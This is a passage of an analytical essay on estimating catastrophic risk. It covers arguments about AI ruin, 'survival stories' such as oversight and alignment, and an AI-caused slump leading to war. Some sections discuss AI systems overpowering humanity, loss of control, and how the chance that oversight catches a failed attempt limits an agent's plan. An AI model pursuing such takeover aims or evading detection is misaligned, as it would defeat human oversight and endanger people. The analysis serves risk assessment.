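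Carlsmith's argument requires six things to go wrong. On the EA Forum, it is contrasted with the view of Nate Soares, who thinks that many different failures could each cause disaster. Soares puts the chance of AI ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. When some readers took him to mean that ruin requires an unlikely series of events, he replied that survival is the outcome that is hard to reach.

In his account, things go well only if there is a workable way to use powerful AI to protect the world, and a leading organization accepts it and has time to carry it out. Researchers must spot every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and the organization must tell real solutions from fake ones while under great pressure. Governments must not get in the way. A failure at any of these points could ruin everything.

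This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy applied to survival, and Soares answers that objection. He accepts that the requirements are correlated and that some can make up for others. People who solve one problem are probably competent enough to solve the next, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Adding requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about that, partly because governments handled the COVID-19 pandemic badly.

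His estimate therefore depends much more on this one judgment about competence than on the length of the list. Disputing a few items will barely change the estimate, but evidence that governments and companies handle AI much better than they handled the pandemic should change it a lot. The list also relies on the disputed assumption that an AI outside human control would defeat humanity.

A long list of routes to disaster can make almost anything look likely if the probability given to each route is slightly too high. Suppose ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, so the chance of at least one is 18%. Someone who gives each route 5% will get 40%. People seldom write out this calculation, and are more likely to say that "the case is disjunctive" and leave the inflated numbers unstated.

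Doubling every probability in a list of routes can at most double the total, whereas doubling every probability in a three-link chain multiplies the result by eight. The greater danger in a list is that people are reluctant to use very small numbers. Someone who never assigns a probability below 1% can name 50 far-fetched independent routes and get a total of 39%, even if the true total is close to zero.

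The criticism applies only if the numbers are too high. A critic should be able to name a route whose probability is inflated, or two routes that are really the same.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive advanced AI and how likely each way is to fail. They describe four "survival stories":

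- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the assessor applies the chain rule to the four failures. "Destroyed" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The estimates cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with a forecast for 2035.

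If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each story's chance of success is 90%, and rises to 66% if each story's chance is 10%. Cappelen and colleagues describe the last two cases as having a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of *survival*, but that is the ratio between the chances of destruction. The chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

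They think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful still needs to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did, or their estimate of the risk will exceed 5%. The reasons for expecting to survive also rest on speculative assumptions, which usually go unstated and are easy to overlook when calling a catastrophe story speculative.

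The method overestimates the risk if it leaves out ways to survive. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a published comment, Dung gives the example of a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, some beyond human control, that prevent one another from taking over. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" wouldn't fix this, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of. The car experiment gives this worry some support.

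Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper limit on the risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which describe particular ways things could go wrong, give a lower limit because they leave out other ways. An assessor should use both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but they think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This works for parties because everyone has been to plenty of them. Nobody has any experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, and even mechanics, who know a great deal about cars, gave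 the missing causes far too little weight.

The limits also depend on the estimates behind them. An inflated probability for a catastrophe story does not give a lower limit. The two methods must also describe the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% and the 0.01% from the most optimistic survival estimates do not necessarily conflict, because his catastrophe is a permanent loss of power, while the definition in *AI Survival Stories* excludes cases where people lose political control but keep much of their personal freedom.

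The same check works for world war by 2035. The world might avoid one if the great powers never reach an armed confrontation, reach one but back down, or fight but stop before the fighting spreads. An assessor who gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 90% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones didn't happen, gets a chance of world war of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2%. If the same assessor's probabilities for mutually exclusive routes to world war add up to 3%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

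### Predicting the ending without the steps

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argues that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. He thinks that if a huge number of AI systems, each about as skilled as a person, worked together to overpower humanity, they could win because they might rival humanity in numbers and resources. Under his assumptions, the computers that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His argument doesn't depend on which plan the systems would choose, and when he describes a scenario, he warns that its details are very unlikely to be right.

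*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about chess. Someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win.

Critics point out that a conflict between humanity and AI lacks the fixed rules, clear winner and long record of past games that chess has. Even "winning" could mean anything from gaining more resources than people have to killing everyone. They add that someone who can predict an ending can usually predict something about the middle. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit Earth can say where it will be next month. A forecaster who expects AI to overpower humanity should likewise be able to name some things that would probably happen first, even if the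 exact path is unknowable.

Karnofsky also describes only what would happen *if* AI systems had this aim, and deliberately leaves aside whether they would. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. So he can believe that such AI systems would probably win and still think disaster may well not happen.

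### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success. If the agent gets one try at each, the plan succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

If the agent instead gets three independent tries at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so each step succeeds 87.5% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 0.875⁵ of the time, or 51%, up from 3% with one try per step, even though each try is still only 50% likely to work.

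But a failed try may alert people who can stop the plan. Suppose each failure has a 40% chance of exposing the plan and ending it. The agent reaches a second try only if the first fails *and* goes unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The chance of completing a step is then

0.5 + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3² × 0.5) = 0.695,

and the chance of completing all five is 0.695⁵, or 16%. Allowing unlimited tries would raise this only to 19%, because exposure usually ends the plan before the extra tries can help. Without any risk of exposure, unlimited tries would make success certain. In this example, the chance of catching a failed attempt therefore matters much more than whether the agent gets three tries or thirty.

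The calculation assumes that every try at a step has the same chance of success. Opponents who adapt will make later tries harder, and an agent that learns from its mistakes will make them easier. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption about each step | Each step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One try at 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Three independent tries at 50% | 87.5% | 51% |
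| The same, but each failure has a 40% chance of ending the plan | 69.5% | 16% |
| Three tries, opponents adapt: 50%, then 30%, then 10% | 68.5% | 15% |
| Three tries, agent learns: 50%, then 60%, then 70% | 94% | 73% |
| Three tries, but the step is equally likely to be easy (80% a try) or hard (20% a try) | 74% | 22% |

The last row shows what happens when failures share a cause. A first try still succeeds half the time on average, but a failure now suggests that the step is hard, so the next try is less likely to work. In the extreme case, half the steps are certain to work and half are impossible, so retrying doesn't help and the plan's chance of success stays at 3%.

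Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. The systems were supposed to be independent, but their control cables ran close together. If each system had a 10% chance of failing, an engineer who assumed independence would put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 100,000. Assuming independence would also make four ways of surviving AI look much safer than they are if one cause, such as a rushed race between companies, could defeat several of them.

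#### Does anyone have the aim?

All these figures also assume that an agent is pursuing the plan. If the chance of that is 10%, a plan with a 16% chance of success adds only 1.6 percentage points to the total risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument for AI catastrophe to look for weaknesses in it. The argument begins with the claim that a superhuman AI system would probably be "goal-directed". Supporters say that goal-directed systems would be valuable to businesses and that training may produce them even if nobody intends it. If the claim is wrong, the retry calculation doesn't apply, because no system would keep retrying a failed plan.

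Danger can build up over time without any such aim. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and capability for one trigger to cause a loss of control. The trigger could be a malfunction, which might occur even if researchers knew how to give AI safe goals. Stix and colleagues give no probability, but if we invent a 2% chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one in nine years is about 17%.

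The running example works more like these accidents than like a plan. A second slump before 2036 would give the chain another chance to happen. After surviving the first, governments might be better prepared, or they might be too poor and unpopular to cope. If each slump had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of war from two slumps would be just under 10%. That figure assumes that both slumps happen and that the first doesn't change the odds for the second.

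## Testing the first link, from AI to economic crisis

In February 2026 a small investment research firm published a detailed story of an AI-caused slump. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo from June 2028, looking back on two years of economic trouble in the United States. Citrini introduces it as "a scenario, not a prediction" and writes at the end that some of the events certainly won't happen. Everything in it dated after February 2026 is invented, including the news headlines. The steps are:

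1. In early 2026, companies start replacing office workers with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Profits and share prices rise, and the companies spend much of the savings on more AI.
2. In late 2026 the damage spreads between companies. The software firm ServiceNow charges its customers for each employee who uses its product, so it loses revenue when they cut staff. It then cuts 15% of its own staff and buys more AI.
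3. In early 2027, consumers' AI agents begin finding the lowest prices and avoiding card fees. Delivery apps, travel sites and card companies lose income.
4. Displaced workers spend less, and people who still have jobs save more in case they are next. By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.
5. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Life insurers hold much of this debt, regulators demand that they keep more capital against it, and markets crash in November 2027.
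6. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its peak. House prices are falling in San Francisco and Seattle, and politicians are still arguing over how to help.

US unemployment peaked at about 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, so the slump in the memo would be about as large as that one, though its cause would be unfamiliar. Even if everything in the memo happened, the first link of the running example might not come true. That link requires output in at least three of the world's ten largest economies to stay 5% or more below its peak for a year. Citrini describes serious trouble in only two of them, the United States and India, and doesn't say how deep the recession would be. But the deadline for the link is the end of 2035, so the absence of a crisis in 2028 wouldn't refute it.

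### What moved the market on February 23

The memo appeared on a Sunday. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821.91 points, or 1.66%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Slides as Dow Drops More Than 800 Points* (2026). In the financial newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas attributed the whole fall in the Dow to the memo.

That gives the memo far too much credit for the fall on February 23. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs the Friday before. He immediately announced a new worldwide tariff of 10%, then raised it to 15% on Saturday. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, names another trigger, Anthropic's announcement of new programming abilities for Claude Code, which hurt IBM and other software stocks. IBM fell 13%. Investors were also nervous about AI before the memo existed.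 On February 12 the S&P 500 lost 1.6%, more than on the 23rd, as they sold companies that AI might harm (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

AI fears of one kind or another probably did more than tariffs to push the market down. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written that day, reports that prices were roughly flat at the open and fell as worries about AI spread from software to financial companies. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* also put AI first. The best sign that the memo itself mattered may be the 6.6% fall in DoorDash's shares. Citrini had singled out the food delivery company as a victim, and neither tariffs nor a better programming tool is an obvious reason to sell it.

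Even if the memo caused the entire fall, that would show only that it frightened investors. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

### Would companies replace people that quickly?

Two days after the memo, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a detailed reply, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). Its first objection is about how fast AI will spread. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. In early 2026, surveys showed little change in the share of working-age Americans using AI at work every day, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

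Citadel adds that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power. Companies competing for it would raise its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

Both points are reasons to doubt Citrini's two-year timetable, but they are weaker evidence about 2035. Flat data could come from the slow early part of an S-curve, just before it steepens. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses were using AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune*. Use was rising gradually, which fits Citadel's view better than Citrini's. But a count of businesses doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI to draft emails from one that has closed a department because of it.

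The cost argument has weakened in one way, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. But in *The Economics of Intelligence*, Citadel's April follow-up, Flight (2026) argues that harder tasks need disproportionately more computing, so shortages of chips and power could still protect many jobs.

### Where does the money go?

Citrini gives the example of a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. Of that, AI suppliers get $15 million, and the rest goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of the money and the people who now receive it spend 60%. Total spending then falls by $9 million, compared with $27 million if we count only the workers.

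Citadel's main objection is that cheaper production lowers prices or raises profits, and either gives somebody more to spend or invest. Citadel also disputes the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. If measured output rises, consumers, investors, governments or foreigners must be buying it, so output can't boom while total demand collapses.

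Citadel is right about the accounting, but the accounting doesn't rule out a recession. Companies that can't sell their goods make fewer of them, so output and demand fall together, as they did in the 1930s. Citrini's memo has US output shrinking in 2027, which is consistent with this. But the memo is wrong to imply that in 2028 the output is "still there" and only the customers are missing.

History supports Citadel's view of what happens eventually. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour workweek, but people chose to consume much more instead, which kept them employed. Citrini replies that every new job in the past needed a human, whereas AI can learn the new jobs too. Nobody can settle this from past technologies. But even if Citrini is wrong about the long run, a few years in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear could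 be enough to cause a crisis.

### A loop with no brake

Citrini's memo describes the slump as a loop with "no natural brake". Companies replace workers, the workers spend less, other companies lose sales, and those companies replace workers too.

That is a claim about a number. Let *r* be the number of further jobs lost for each job lost in the previous round. If *r* is below 1 and stays the same, the total number of jobs lost for each original one is

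1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

A million job losses grow to two million and stop if *r* is 0.5, or to ten million if *r* is 0.9. The losses keep growing without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. Citrini gives no estimate of *r*. Lower prices, new jobs, unemployment benefits and cheaper credit all reduce it.

Citrini says cutting interest rates would help the financial side of the crisis but not the underlying problem, because AI would still be cheaper than people. A rate cut won't give a product manager her job back, but it can reduce her mortgage payment and encourage spending that employs somebody else. A central bank can also lend to institutions that would otherwise have to sell assets in a panic, which matters most in the fifth step. Inflation could limit its freedom to do this. The Bank of England raised interest rates in October 2026 for the first time in more than three years and expected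 inflation to approach 5% in 2027.

Governments have moved faster than the memo assumes. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, the US Congress passed about $2 trillion in relief. Citrini answers that everyone expected the pandemic to end. That is a good reason to doubt that governments would support displaced workers for decades, but a weaker reason to doubt they would for the first year or two.

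Small programs won't be enough. RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found to prepare workers for AI, began with more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The memo's unemployment rate would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than in early 2026, so the nonprofit's starting funds would come to about $50 for each of them.

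Citadel concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would need five things at once: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labor, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited growth in computing. This list is too demanding, because a slump can happen even when all the opposing forces are present, if they are too weak in total. The 2008 crisis doubled US unemployment without near-total replacement of labor and despite a large government response.

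The table marks the steps that need this.

| Step | Forces against it | Must all of them together be too weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cut some office jobs. | Slow adoption, costly computing | No |
| Unemployment passes 10% by mid-2028. | The same, plus new jobs and government support | Yes |
| Delivery apps and card companies lose income. | Customer loyalty, new products | No |
| Spending falls across the whole economy. | Lower prices, spending from profits, new investment, benefits, rate cuts | Yes |
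| Some software companies default. | Lenders who agree to wait | No |
| Defaults cause a financial crash. | Funds that investors can't withdraw from, insurers' reserves, central bank lending | Yes |

Most of the memo's vivid detail supports the "no" rows, so a reader could accept everything it says about ServiceNow and DoorDash and still think a national slump is unlikely.

### What the job figures show so far

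Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. (Citrini uses "white-collar" more broadly, to cover half of all workers.)

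The affected industries are producing more with fewer people. Employment in finance, insurance, information and professional services has fallen about 2% since late 2022, while real output has risen about 16%, according to Burning Glass figures in Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article. The memo's story begins this way, but hiring elsewhere has more than made up for the lost jobs, as Citadel would expect.

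AI can't be the whole explanation, because the decline began years before companies had AI agents that could do long tasks. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use a lot of AI but hardly changed in the economy as a whole, which is a more specific sign of AI's effect.

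The report also finds that companies are mostly hiring less rather than laying people off. The later steps of the memo, however, depend on well-paid people losing jobs they already have. Citrini's typical victim is a manager who earned $180,000 and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. A graduate who can't find a first office job has much less spending to cut, and usually no mortgage to default on.

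Forecasts also differ from the memo on who will lose work and how fast. The McKinsey study *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers may need to change occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. The memo's extra 10 million unemployed is a similar number, but it is reached in a little more than two years. More than 70% of the declining jobs in the study are in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, whereas Citrini's collapse in spending depends on high earners losing their jobs.

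Employers around the world expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace 18 million by 2032, according to a World Economic Forum survey described in IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). These totals are nearly equal, but they don't show when the jobs would be created or lost, and a slump could follow if most of the losses came first. Workers may also find it hard to change jobs, since 44% of the roles most similar to a declining role are declining too.

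The link depends on trouble in several large economies, so evidence from outside the United States matters. Garrett's *The Barrel-Shaped Workforce* cites a survey of 1,001 British businesses in which 36% had cut entry-level roles in the past year. That looks like the American pattern, though the survey can't show how many of those roles AI replaced.

### A crash that needs AI to disappoint

AI could also cause a crisis by earning too little. *Hyperscalers*, the technology companies that run the largest data centers, are borrowing heavily to build more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by financially strong companies.

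In its November 2026 report, the Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In one circular arrangement, the chipmaker Nvidia guarantees some obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. If one of them fails, Nvidia can lose a customer and have to cover the debts it guaranteed. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts the hyperscalers' total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion. It also cites the Bank's warning that the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

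An investment crash depends on AI disappointing, whereas the crisis in Citrini's memo depends on it succeeding. In the memo, Nvidia is still reporting record revenue after the recession has begun. In an investment crash, chip orders collapse, construction stops and lenders take losses, perhaps before AI has replaced many people. Good news about AI revenue therefore makes the memo's crisis more likely and an investment crash less likely.

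They could still happen together. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed to lay far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed, and many of them went bankrupt even though the internet succeeded. Competition could likewise make AI so cheap that it replaces workers and ruins its investors.

A fall in share prices alone probably wouldn't cause an economic crisis. A Goldman Sachs economist quoted in *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026) estimated in February that a lasting 10% drop would take about 0.5 percentage points off US growth in 2026. Scaling that up to the memo's 38% drop gives about 2 points, well short of the 5% fall in output that the link requires. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002, and the United States had only a mild recession. The 2008 crash did far more damage because it crippled lending.

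The Bank worries that stress in one part of the financial system could spread to others. By late November, major share indices had fallen 4–6% in three months on doubts about AI, but the effects on other markets were limited, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was also planning to reduce the capital that British lenders must hold. It presumably thinks they can absorb losses, but the change would leave them with less capital to do so.

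### An illustrative range

The estimates below are illustrative judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Each cause is something that happens by the end of 2035, and "crisis" means what it does in the first link.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI quickly displaces workers in several major economies. | 20% | 50% |
| If so, this causes the crisis. | 5% | 15% |
| **Job-loss route** | **1%** | **7.5%** |
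| Investment in AI collapses. | 30% | 60% |
| If so, this causes the crisis. | 3% | 10% |
| **Investment-crash route** | **0.9%** | **6%** |
| **Either route** | **about 2%** | **about 13%** |

The first row goes as high as 50% because AI agents are improving quickly and nine years is a long time, even though few companies have replaced many people yet. The second row is low because all the opposing forces in the "yes" rows would have to be too weak in more than one country. An investment collapse is quite likely at some point because much of the spending relies on borrowed money and hoped-for profits, but most such collapses don't cause a slump this deep. The total allows for a small overlap between the routes. A middle estimate is about 5%.

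Past crises offer a rough check. Leaving aside wars and pandemics, the world has had one or two slumps this deep and widespread in the past century. The 1930s clearly qualify, and 2008–2009 is borderline. At that rate, the chance of another within nine years, from any economic cause, is 9–17%. An estimate of 5% for AI alone is substantial by comparison, and 13% would make AI about as likely to cause such a slump as all the usual causes combined.

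The definition of a crisis also lowers the job-loss estimate. AI could put millions of people out of work while total output kept rising, and that wouldn't count as a crisis under the link's current wording. An assessor who thinks mass unemployment could lead to war even in a growing economy should add an unemployment threshold to the claim and raise the estimate.

Some observations would move the two routes in opposite directions.

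| Observation | Job-loss route | Investment-crash route |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue grows faster than their debt. | Up | Down |
| AI companies miss their revenue forecasts and struggle to borrow. | Down | Up |
| Experienced office workers lose their jobs and are still unemployed a year later. | Up | Little change |
| Mortgage defaults rise among people with good credit in cities with many office jobs. | Up | Little change |
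| An AI company defaults, and borrowing costs jump for businesses unrelated to AI. | Little change | Up |
| High inflation stops central banks from cutting rates in a downturn. | Up | Up |
| Governments quickly expand income support when job losses rise. | Down | Down |

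## Testing the second link, from economic crisis to war

In April 1982 Argentina's military government, which had failed to reform a collapsing economy, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. The invasion made the generals briefly popular, but Britain retook the islands in June and the government's leader lost power within days. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) looked up the motives for wars between states since 1870 and counted the Falklands War as one of only six in which short-term economic trouble played an important part. They list 229 motives, about three per war, which implies a total of roughly 75 wars.

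The second link of the running example starts from a slump worse than the trouble behind most of those six wars. Its threshold for a war, 1,000 battle deaths within a year, is almost the same as Federle and colleagues' threshold.

### Four ways a slump could lead to war

A *diversionary war* is a war that a leader starts to distract from trouble at home. The leader may want a foreigner to blame, or may expect to lose office anyway and gamble on a victory. A president with a 10% chance of reelection might be tempted by a war that she has a 30% chance of winning, if winning would keep her in power.

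A slump can also change who governs. Voters blame the established parties and turn to a radical one, whose leaders want a war for reasons of their own. The economy may have recovered by the time they start it.

The third mechanism is a *commitment problem*, which arises when a country can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is stronger. James Fearon used this idea to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two countries claim a territory that will be valuable for decades. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning a war for it today but will have only a 40% chance in ten years, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting now is worth 60% of the territory to the declining country, while waiting will leave it with about 40%. Its rival would be willing to promise it 65% forever, because keeping 35%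 is better than the 20% the rival could expect from fighting. But nothing would hold the rival to that promise in ten years, so the declining country attacks now.

If the declining country's losses from the war exceeded 30% of the territory's value, it would do better to wait. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) applies the same reasoning to trade wars, where the declining power strikes first if the shift in power is large and it would lose little by fighting.

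The fourth mechanism is the loss of trade. Countries that trade a lot have more to lose from fighting. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) found that economically important trade made deadly disputes less likely between 1885 and 1992. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that what matters is the trade a country expects in the future. A country that depends on imported oil has a reason to stay at peace while it expects the oil to keep coming, but if it expects a rival to cut off its supply, it has a reason to seize an oil field.

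| Mechanism | Who starts the war | When | What kind of slump makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A leader in political trouble | During the slump | One that people blame on their government |
| Radical parties | A new government | Often years later | One that discredits the moderate parties |
| Commitment problem | A country that is losing ground | While it still has a good chance of winning | One that hurts some countries much more than others |
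| Lost trade | A country that depends on foreign goods or markets | When it expects to be cut off | One in which governments put up trade barriers |

The third row implies that a slump which hurts every great power equally gives none of them a new reason to attack. An AI-caused slump might well be uneven, because the countries that lead in AI could be gaining military strength while others lose jobs and tax revenue. But if fear of a rival's AI would have caused a war even without the slump, that war doesn't count toward the link from economic crisis to war.

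*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that shifts in power had only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a war to stop a rising rival. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that economic shifts large and fast enough for Fearon's argument to apply are extremely rare, and that the weaker side started most of the major wars of the 20th century.

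Monteiro and Debs offer a different commitment problem to explain this. A dominant country fears that a weaker one will turn economic growth into military power, so it restricts the weaker country's access to resources and markets. It can't credibly promise to stop. In their model, war breaks out when these restrictions waste more wealth than a war would cost both sides combined. Even a rising country may then fight, although by Fearon's reasoning it should wait until it is stronger.

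### Civil wars, disputes and wars

Studies of economic slumps and conflict seem to contradict each other, partly because they count different things. Some count civil wars, while others count *militarized disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, usually without killing many people. The second link, however, requires a full war between states.

The evidence is best for conflict inside countries. *The Temporal Links between Conflict and Economic Activity* (Blomberg and Hess, 2002) used data on 152 countries from 1950 to 1992 to estimate how a country's chance of moving between peace and conflict depended on the state of its economy. A recession by itself significantly raised the chance of internal conflict, and a recession combined with a foreign conflict raised it further. Conflict in turn made recessions more likely, so a country could get stuck in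 a cycle of poverty and violence.

A civil war doesn't count as the war in this link, but it could lead to one that does. Blomberg and Hess also found that in countries already in conflict at home, recessions raised the risk of conflict with other countries. If a foreign state joins a civil war and takes over most of the fighting, researchers reclassify it as a war between states.

The evidence on disputes is mixed. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000. For pairs of countries that were neighbors or included a major power, it estimated that the democracy had, on average, about a 1% chance of starting a dispute with the other country in a given year. A recession added about 0.4 percentage points if the leader could run again, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.9 points, but made no clear difference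 if the leader couldn't.

This is what the theory of diversionary war predicts, because a leader who can't be reelected has less to gain from distracting voters. But the main measure of recession was loose, counting any year in which output was below its long-run trend, and many such years are ones nobody would call a crisis. Zeigler and colleagues got similar results when they counted only years in which output fell, though neither measure separates a mild downturn from a severe one.

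Jung (2024), in *Economic slowdowns and international conflict*, also found a link. Among pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, a state was more likely to start a conflict when its growth was slowing. When an autocracy attacked a democracy, the victim was often a weaker trading partner that couldn't easily retaliate.

Others find that politics matters more than the economy. *Politics or the economy* (2009) finds that in developed democracies, right-wing governments start more disputes, and economic conditions have a smaller effect. *Democracy and Diversion*, which covers industrialized democracies from 1950 to 1997, finds that a poor economy leads to disputes mainly under minority governments or divided parties, perhaps because they struggle to pass laws that would help the economy. There is even evidence that leaders likely to lose office start fewer crises. Zeigler and colleagues say of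 research on diversionary war that "rarely has so much sustained attention yielded such inconsistent results".

The effect mostly disappears for full wars. When Federle and colleagues reanalyzed Jung's evidence and counted only wars between states, slowing growth no longer made any difference. Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, studied states from 1875 to 1999 and found that growth raised the risk of violent conflict between states, but found no support for the idea that slowdowns cause it. Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, also found that growth raises the risk, and suggested that a long boom makes leaders and the public too optimistic about using force.

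Federle and colleagues also tested whether growth and inflation over the previous four years helped predict where wars would break out. They found no evidence of this for wars between states (p = 0.94 for growth and inflation together), but they did find evidence for civil and colonial wars (p = 0.03).

That test is weaker evidence against diversionary war than it looks. It predicts which country a war will be fought in, which is usually the country under attack. But a leader who starts a diversionary war sends the army abroad to distract from a bad economy at home. Argentina was in a slump in 1982, for example, but the war it started was fought on the Falklands. There were also fewer than 80 outbreaks to study, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

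Even so, it makes sense that slumps would lead to disputes more often than to wars. A leader who wants to distract voters can do it with threats and a naval exercise. A long war costs money that the government doesn't have, and losing it may remove the leader from power.

### An experiment with a shrinking pie

Experiments avoid some of the problems of historical data because the researcher decides how the economy changes. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had 296 students at a Chinese university play a 21-round game in pairs. In each round, the players could share a sum of money equally, or either could challenge the other. A challenge destroyed 10% of the money and cost the challenger another 1%, and the players then split the rest according to their strength. Over the game, one player's strength rose from 20% to 80% while the other's fell from 80% to 20%.

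The sum of money shrank from round to round in some games, stayed the same in others, and grew in the rest. Purely selfish players should have fought in 76% of rounds in all three types of game.

| Economic prospects | Rounds with a conflict | Initially stronger player challenges in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 74% | 83% |
| Constant | 68% | 66% |
| Growing | 58% | 56% |

The difference in conflict between declining and growing prospects was statistically significant, but the difference between constant and growing prospects was not. Pairs that fought in the first round fought in 78% of later rounds, compared with 38% for pairs that began peacefully.

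The experiment supports the idea that people are less willing to cooperate when they expect less to share later. We can learn little from it about how often countries would go to war, because it made fighting far too attractive. In the first round, the stronger player got 50% of the money by keeping the peace and 71% by challenging a partner who kept the peace. Real wars rarely offer such a safe profit, and the players did not risk being killed or voted out.

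Jiang and colleagues also asked 813 Americans about the next decade, and the respondents thought conflict between the United States and China would be more likely if the world economy slowed down. Their answers show only that the story sounds convincing, which was already clear.

### Wars that cause slumps

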